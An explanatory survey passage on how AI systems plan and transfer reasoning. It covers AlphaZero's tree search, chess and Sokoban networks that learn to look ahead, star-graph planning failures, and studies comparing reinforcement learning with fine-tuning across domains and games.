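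Some studies are more positive. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents traded profitably in live markets and often beat buying and holding. But returns from one agent design trading Tesla shares ranged from −38.7% to 21.9%, depending on which language model it used. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that models prompted to reason step by step beat Spain's main stock index by a statistically significant 3.04% a month. That would compound to about 43% a year, which is so large that it needs replication. The advantage was not significant with plain questions, and with structured prompts it was significant for only two of the four models.

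Markets are also an unusually hard test of decision-making because one trader can beat the market only if others do worse. A model could make sensible decisions and still have no advantage over well-informed rivals. Elm Wealth expects AI to be more useful for decisions such as how much to save, where one person's good choice doesn't make another's less effective.

The agents were much better at following a strategy than at finding a profitable one. Wang chose a rule, to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, and added it to the instructions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna put a smaller share of its money in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

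## How search and learned look-ahead turn recognition into planning

Search means simulating possible sequences of actions and comparing them before choosing one. A chess program can try a move, a reply and a second move on a simulated board and then take them all back, whereas a trader usually finds out whether a trade was wise only after making it. Search can turn a network that only recognises good moves and positions into a planner. Some networks also learn to look ahead internally, without a search program.

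### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position s and outputs a probability P(s, a) for each move a, which indicates how promising the move looks. It also outputs a value v, which predicts the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. This is pattern recognition, because the network doesn't try any moves.

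A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, tries the moves. It builds a tree of possible futures through many short simulations, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly takes the move with the highest score and applies the rules of the game, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and gives probabilities for the moves available there.
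3. The search adds the position to the tree. It then updates the visit count N and the average value Q of every move on the way there.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the score for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that plays only Go:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Total visits is the sum of the visits to all the moves from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

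Suppose c = 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 of them to move A, 15 to move B and 5 to moves with lower scores.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.6 · 10 / 81 = 0.074 | 0.574 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.3 · 10 / 16 = 0.188 | 0.638 |

The search examines B next, even though A has the better average so far. If B's average stayed at 0.45, B would get the next nine visits, and then A would have the higher score again. If those visits uncovered a strong continuation, B's average would rise and the search would keep exploring it.

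After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Early in each training game, it instead chose moves at random, with probability proportional to their visits, so that the games varied.

### How the search trains the network

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so its results can serve as training data. Let π(a) be the share of visits that went to move a, and let z be the final result of the game. Training adjusts the network to reduce

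loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log P(s, a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term trains the network to predict who will win. The second moves its probabilities towards the search's choices. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.80 for A and 0.15 for B, so training would raise the network's probability for A from 0.6 and lower its probability for B from 0.3. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. The process starts from random play and uses no human games.

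Silver and colleagues measured how much the search adds to playing strength after training. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. All the programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
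| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was rated 3,055, nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which did search. Adding search to the network raised its rating by 2,130 points. Search also contributed a lot to the network's own rating, since the network had learned by imitating it.

The same team trained another network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Predicting an expert's moves well doesn't guarantee finding the best ones.

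Search can also repeat the network's mistakes, because it relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. That is probably why the Go program KataGo still lost to its specially trained opponent even when it searched very deeply.

### One algorithm, three separate networks

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used one algorithm, AlphaZero, for all three games, with the same network design and almost the same settings. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), and 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

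As with AlphaGo, the method is general, but the trained networks are not. The team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, which took about nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go. A network trained on chess takes chess positions as input and produces chess moves as output, so it can't play Go at all.

The method also needs most of a planning problem to be specified in advance. AlphaGo Zero's developers list what they would have to replace for a different game: the legal moves, the rules that determine each new position, the scoring, and the shape of the board in the network's input. MuZero, a later program, learns its own model of how the game changes, but its developers still have to define success. Almost none of this is specified for a fraud strategy, so an insurer would have to specify it, which is the open-ended part of the job, before AlphaZero's method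 could help.

### Grandmaster chess without search

A network that can imitate search may eventually be able to do without it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the search engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This gave 15.3 billion labels, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days to produce. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the labels. To play, the model scores each legal move and picks the best.

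The model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so memorising positions can't explain the result.

A tournament between programs shows how much search still adds. These ratings are on a different scale from the Go ratings above.

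| Chess program | Move with the highest probability | Move with the highest predicted value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2,711 |

The model played without searching, but Stockfish had done a huge amount of search to label the model's training data. The experiment shows that a network can store an approximation of a planner's answers and apply it to new positions, but not that a network could reach this level without a planner to learn from. The model remained about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its data.

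The model was weak in winning positions. When several moves looked certain to win, it chose among them almost at random, and because it kept no record of its earlier moves, it could switch between two winning plans without completing either. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the model gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The model's ratings therefore include some help from search.

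### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could play this well by recognising thousands of patterns, or it could be working out future moves somewhere in its layers. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns the same way as AlphaZero, is well suited to investigating this question because its network represents each of the 64 squares separately.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined this network without its search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about h4, where the rook lands on the third move.

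The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, so that a different move was best. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the activations for the third move's square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the changed square, the most influential other square produced an average reduction of only 0.55.

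They also found a connection that passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly between positions.

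This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions, which the researchers selected on purpose, but weak evidence of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Much of the machinery is also specific to chess and would be useless for planning a delivery route. Jenner and colleagues found 22 components that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and evidence that the network uses them to work out the consequences of future moves.

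Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions, yet the last layers usually replaced a forcing move with a quiet, safe one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles.

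To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers shifted the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change helped on 519 and hurt on 129, so the preference for safety is sometimes correct.

External search can correct many of these errors. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two would have been enough to prefer the correct move. Leela found the solutions when it had enough time to search.

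### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Leela's network learned from the results of search, but a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan from rewards alone, with no planner to imitate and no built-in model of the game. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

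To test whether the network used these routes, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally took the short one. They then edited the activations to indicate that nothing would ever move along the short route and that the first move would be towards the long one. This is the same kind of test as changing a disc in the Othello network, except that the edit changes the planned moves instead of the current board.

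| Edited plan | Took the long route | After a random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are for edits to the last of the network's three layers. In the other two layers, edits to the player's path also worked at least 90% of the time, but edits to a box's path worked only 56.2% and 72.7% of the time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network builds its plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route reaches an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over. Clearing the memory of the parts that store routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining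 parts.

The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times stronger. This is a promising sign that a learned planning procedure can generalise beyond its training cases. But the connections encode what happens when a player pushes a box, so the result is still near transfer, from small Sokoban levels to a large one.

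### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, but they can prepare for a later word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published an example on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

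When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, to lead up to "habit". They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time, often in a sentence where the word made sense. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, these edits had an effect only at the line break, which suggests that the model chose its rhyme there.

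As with world models, a successful probe isn't enough to establish planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the later numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6, but continuing that list doesn't require a plan. For planning, they require an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a similar standard.

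Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making those features five times stronger made "an" much more likely.

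The same models did little planning in poems. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but the researchers found no sign that they wrote the middle of the line to lead up to it. Planning in this family therefore seems to improve with model size, starting with very short distances. The results for Claude come from a different model, so they don't contradict this.

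Language models probably need to develop longer plans as they write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to test whether models work out a whole chain of reasoning before writing it, and concluded that this is unlikely.

### The first step on a star-shaped graph

Training a model to predict the next token can fail to teach look-ahead even on a very simple problem, such as one Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan described in 2024. Their problem uses a star graph, which has several arms that meet at a central point, and every point has a random label. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections and the label at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to that end.

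Only the first step is difficult, because the model has to trace the connections back from the goal to choose the right arm. After that, each point has only one way forward.

During training, the model always sees the correct path so far. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes how this leads to failure in two stages:

1. The model quickly learns to predict the later points by finding the connection that starts at the previous one. It can do this without looking at the goal.
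2. The later points then provide no further training signal that could help with the first step. The model has to learn to choose the arm from that single token, and it doesn't get beyond chance.

High accuracy on individual steps can hide this failure. Suppose there are five arms, each with four points beyond the centre, and a model guesses which arm to take, then follows it correctly. The model gets the first step right 20% of the time. It gets every later step right when it is given the correct path so far. Its average accuracy per step is (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 80%, but it completes only 20% of the paths.

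Later pretraining on ordinary text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 50 star graphs with 25 arms each. The model had 16 attempts at each graph and solved none. Choosing an arm at random each time and following it correctly would solve about 48% of the graphs, since 1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.48. The model did worse because it kept favouring the wrong arm.

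Researchers have found several remedies, most of which change what the network has to predict:

- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added the task of ranking future tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five arms and a path length of five, this was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy. Predicting four future tokens at once failed.
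- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The results suggest that this helps it find a general solution from limited data.
- *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) used models that don't have to write from left to right. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because each point has only one neighbour closer to the centre.
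- *Thinking into the Future* (2026) let a model run several steps ahead internally before writing a token. This improved results on Sudoku and other structured puzzles.

Success rates from different papers aren't always comparable. The original test used a fixed set of 200,000 training graphs, while some later studies generated new graphs for every training step. *Next-Latent Prediction* gives this difference as the reason two rival methods scored lower in its tests. New graphs may discourage memorising, as a greater variety of tasks seemed to do in the regression experiments. These remedies also leave open whether a network that learns to look ahead on star graphs becomes better at planning anything else.

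A model can also solve the problem without looking ahead, by searching in the text it writes. It can follow an arm, reach the wrong end, return to the centre and try another. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) uses a version of the star graph that allows these detours to give a simple picture of how reasoning models explore and backtrack. With 25 arms, a model that never repeated one would need 13 attempts on average. It would have to recognise each dead end and keep track of the arms it had tried.

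## Reasoning trained in one domain and tested in others

When a language model solves a star graph by following one arm, recognising a dead end and trying another, it uses a strategy that would work on many other problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a model use such strategies more often. If the strategies are general, a model trained only on mathematics should also improve at coding, science and planning.

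The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. A right answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the steps of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore depends on a base model (the model before this training) that already succeeds some of the time.

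### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more of their gains than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size, design and data.

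The team therefore ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another attempted the problems itself and received a reward for correct final answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Kind of test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
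|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy lost more than half its score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a text. The fine-tuned copy's behaviour had also changed more widely. When both copies wrote a resignation email, the base model ranked 14 of the tokens in the reinforcement-learning copy's answer differently, compared with 158 in the fine-tuned copy's. Many of the 158 were words for reconsidering a calculation, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which were irrelevant to the email.

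Most of the gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a set of planning questions on which the base model scored 10.7 and the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 65.4. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while fine-tuning raised it only to 37.5. A later study measured the same base model at 54.3 on ACPBench, so the low starting score was probably due more to the test's settings or answer format than to poor planning.

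That study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trained two base models on 48,000 mathematics problems from the same collection. One was Qwen3-14B-Base again, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers then gave both models 14 tests outside mathematics. The table shows six of these and one mathematics test, with RL for reinforcement learning and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.

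| Test | Qwen base | Qwen RL | Qwen SFT | Gemma base | Gemma RL | Gemma SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
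| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

On 8 of the 14 tests, reinforcement learning raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The changes were smaller than a point in two of these cases and larger in the rest. Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen better at planning questions and worse at using tools but had the opposite effect on Gemma, so a developer who tested only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

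Some of the losses came from new behaviors rather than lost knowledge. In one tool-use problem, a user asked for five facts about axolotls. Qwen's base model correctly called an axolotl-fact tool once. After training, Qwen made the same call but then made up more of the conversation and called the tool again, so it failed the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 tests and Qwen's on 10. Both models scored zero on a test that asks them to judge, yes or no, whether an answer contains false information. Guessing would get about half right, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required form. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the training hurt Gemma more because the solutions it imitated came from a Qwen model, whose reasoning was less like Gemma's than like Qwen's.

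Some of this forgetting may be due to the learning rate rather than to imitation. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning.

### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it never could before, or that it more reliably solves those it sometimes got right. Researchers use Pass@N to help separate the two. It is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

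Pass@N = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When N is large, Pass@N measures coverage, or how many problems the model can solve at least once in N attempts. A made-up test with two problems shows how accuracy can rise while coverage falls.

| | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | almost 100% |
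| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem in six tests. The table gives results for Qwen on five of the tests, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes across a grid, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
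|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

The most striking transfer was to BoxNet, where training on mathematics enabled the model to solve many more planning puzzles when given many attempts. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training raised the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) to 67%. Gemma's coverage also rose, from 16% to 30%, though its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

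The study trained three models with reinforcement learning (Qwen on mathematics, Qwen on mathematics and code, and Gemma on mathematics) and tested each on all six benchmarks. Coverage, measured by Pass@1024, fell in 11 of the 18 cases, usually while Pass@1 rose. The gains were largest on BoxNet, where the base models had solved the smallest share of problems.

Many of these changes in coverage are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and Qwen's score dropped because it no longer solved two of them. The base model had solved one of those questions three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so the loss could easily be due to chance. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, and a model that guessed at random would almost certainly get every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the base model's score of 100% is little evidence that it knows science.

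### How training changes the choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain why the same training helps some tasks and hurts others by dividing a model's answer into two stages. The model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely. This change carries over more strongly to new problems that the model represents more like the training problems.

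For any target problem, the theory adds up how strongly the training problems support each strategy, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. Let S be the set of strategies with the most support. If training continues until nothing more changes, the probability of choosing strategy z becomes

P_after(z) = P_before(z) / P_before(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise

P_before(S) is the total probability the base model gave to the strategies in S. Suppose the base model chooses among three strategies, and training supports two of them, A and B, equally.

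| Strategy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 |

If the model always carries out its chosen strategy perfectly, its accuracy on a target that needs B rises from 30% to 33%. On a target that needs C, accuracy falls from 10% to zero because the model no longer uses C, though it can still carry it out just as well as before.

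Under the same theory, supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the example solutions. If every relevant example used A, the model would always choose A, and accuracy on the target that needs B would fall from 30% to zero, even if B also solved every training problem. This could be why this kind of training often causes more forgetting.

The example depends on several assumptions besides perfect execution. A and B must be exactly tied for the most support, since any lead for A would eventually eliminate B. The penalty for moving away from the base model must be almost zero, but not zero. The theory also assumes that the model's representation of each problem is fixed and that training problems don't interfere with each other. A real run stops long before the limit, so C would become rarer but probably not disappear.

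Training can also change coverage just by changing the probabilities of existing strategies. A problem that needs C is almost certain to be solved within 1,024 attempts before training, but can't be solved in that many afterwards. Coverage can also rise if training makes a very rare strategy more likely. Raising its probability from 0.02% to 0.2%, for example, would raise the chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts from 19% to 87%. The gain on BoxNet therefore doesn't prove that Qwen learned a new way to plan.

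The researchers also looked directly for changes in strategy. They gave Qwen 240 questions in mathematics, science and coding, and collected 16 answers to each question before training and 16 after. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, while all 16 answers from the trained model used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that could contain the answer.

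About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This isn't strong evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The theory explains transfer better than it predicts it, because nobody can yet list the strategies inside a large model or measure how much support each gets from 48,000 problems. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements had the same weakness.

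### A good strategy that disappears on harder problems

In simpler tasks, researchers can see which strategy a model uses and control how far the test differs from training. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model an output and a short program that turns one string of digits into another. The model had to find several inputs that would produce that output.

Suppose each output digit is the difference between two neighbouring input digits, ignoring the sign, and the output is 22. The model can work out that the two input digits must differ by 2, and answer 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. It can instead guess whole strings and check them one by one, which they call enumeration.

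Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on 18 such programs. Each problem asked for two inputs and used outputs of four to six digits. On six unfamiliar programs of the same kind, the model was right about 91% of the time and used derivation, the better strategy, in 85% of its responses. It learned this strategy even though the training did not reward its reasoning steps.

The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. Asking for three to six inputs did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 80%. But the share of derivation fell below half when the outputs were longer, when longer outputs were combined with more inputs to find, and when the program changed the length of the string. Accuracy in that last case was only 6%. Most failures were long runs of guesses that continued until the model reached its length limit.

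The model could use derivation, and it had earned its training rewards by answering correctly rather than by exploiting a loophole. But it didn't use derivation consistently when the problems changed. A test on familiar problems would not have revealed this, even if it had checked the reasoning as well as the answers.

Pang and Wang found that it helped to replace half of the training problems with programs for which every output has exactly one possible input, even though these resemble the test less, since the test asks for several inputs. On programs that change the string's length, derivation rose from 48% to 92% of responses and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

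The probable reason is that guessing rarely succeeds on problems with only one answer. A random guess at a five-digit input has one chance in 100,000 of being right, compared with one in 100 if 1,000 inputs would work. Deriving the answer narrows the possibilities much faster, because an equation that fixes one digit eliminates 90% of the remaining candidates, while a wrong guess eliminates one. Problems with a single answer therefore make the difference in reward between deriving and guessing much larger.

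Other experiments support this explanation. Cutting the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which leaves less room for guessing, also increased derivation. Training on a greater variety of many-answer programs did not bring the same improvement, so variety alone does not explain the improvement.

The remedy restored the use of derivation much more fully than it restored accuracy. Three-quarters of the answers on the hardest set were still wrong, because a model can use derivation and still make arithmetic mistakes. Raising the share of one-answer problems in training from half to three-quarters made the model use derivation more often but lowered its accuracy. In one response, it worked out the first few steps correctly, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and then gave two wrong answers.

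The researchers also gave both versions of the model six mathematics tests. The base model averaged 35.1%, the version trained only on many-answer programs 35.9%, and the version trained on both kinds 39.8%. This suggests some far transfer, but the biggest gain was about six more correct answers on a 40-question test. On two larger tests, the mixed version scored 2.3 points higher than the base model (OlympiadBench) and 0.2 points lower (MATH500).

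### Training on games and puzzles

Games can provide endless practice with automatic rewards, and they resemble school subjects much less than mathematics resembles coding. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model guides a snake towards apples on a 10 by 10 board while avoiding the walls, the snake's own body and a rival snake. It has to name the best next move and all the fatal ones. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90° or 180°.

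The table gives average scores on three groups of visual tests. The last column covers arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks and other objects.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
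| Snake, by supervised fine-tuning | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |

Training on Snake raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points when the prompts contained mathematical hints written by another language model, GPT-4o, but by only 0.3 points without them. The prompts with hints gave the positions of the snakes and apples as coordinates and included an instruction to find the nearest apple by Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance.

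The Rotation prompts were even closer to a geometry lesson. Each included one of five hints, on topics such as rotation matrices, polar coordinates and axes of symmetry, with a worked example. The prompts contained both equations and worked solutions, although Xie and colleagues say their model never saw either during training, so part of its gain in geometry may come from practising geometry.

The improvement in counting objects is harder to dismiss. It was nearly as large without the hints and vanished when the rewards were random, so practice at formatting answers correctly can't explain it. It also hardly depended on seeing the game, since a version of the model trained only on written descriptions of the board scored 80.1. Snake may have taught the model to keep track of positions, or just to reason at greater length before answering. The experiment can't separate these explanations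 because responses got longer during training.

The game-trained model also scored a total of 2,251 points across seven unfamiliar Atari games, compared with 1,253 for the base model. This total is a poor measure of general skill because the games have different scoring systems. Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 of the extra points, while the score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of Sokoban and Tetris. It then tested them on both games and on several other tasks, including Blocksworld (a classic planning problem about stacking blocks), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIRD (database queries) and WebShop (simulated online shopping).

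| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

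Sokoban training more than tripled the score on two-dimensional Blocksworld but did not improve the score on the text version. A general improvement in planning should have raised both. The model may instead have become better at reading a layout of objects and tracking how it changes, which is useful in both Sokoban and the two-dimensional puzzle. The gain on WebShop could also come from a shared skill, because the games and the shopping task both require a series of actions with feedback between them. No control group practised this format on something other than a game.

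Neither game improved scores in school mathematics (GSM8K) or database queries (BIRD). GSM8K scores had little room to improve, but BIRD scores fell. In a comparison of eight leading models, those that were better at Sokoban also tended to be better at mathematics and coding, but training a model on Sokoban did not produce the gains that this correlation might suggest.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *ChessArena* that Qwen3-8B also improved at coding, mathematics and logical reasoning after they trained it on chess. The model learned first from written discussions of chess, then from selected reasoning in games that language models had played against each other, and finally through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Stockfish's evaluation of its moves. The researchers suggest that strategic reasoning learned in chess may carry over to other domains.

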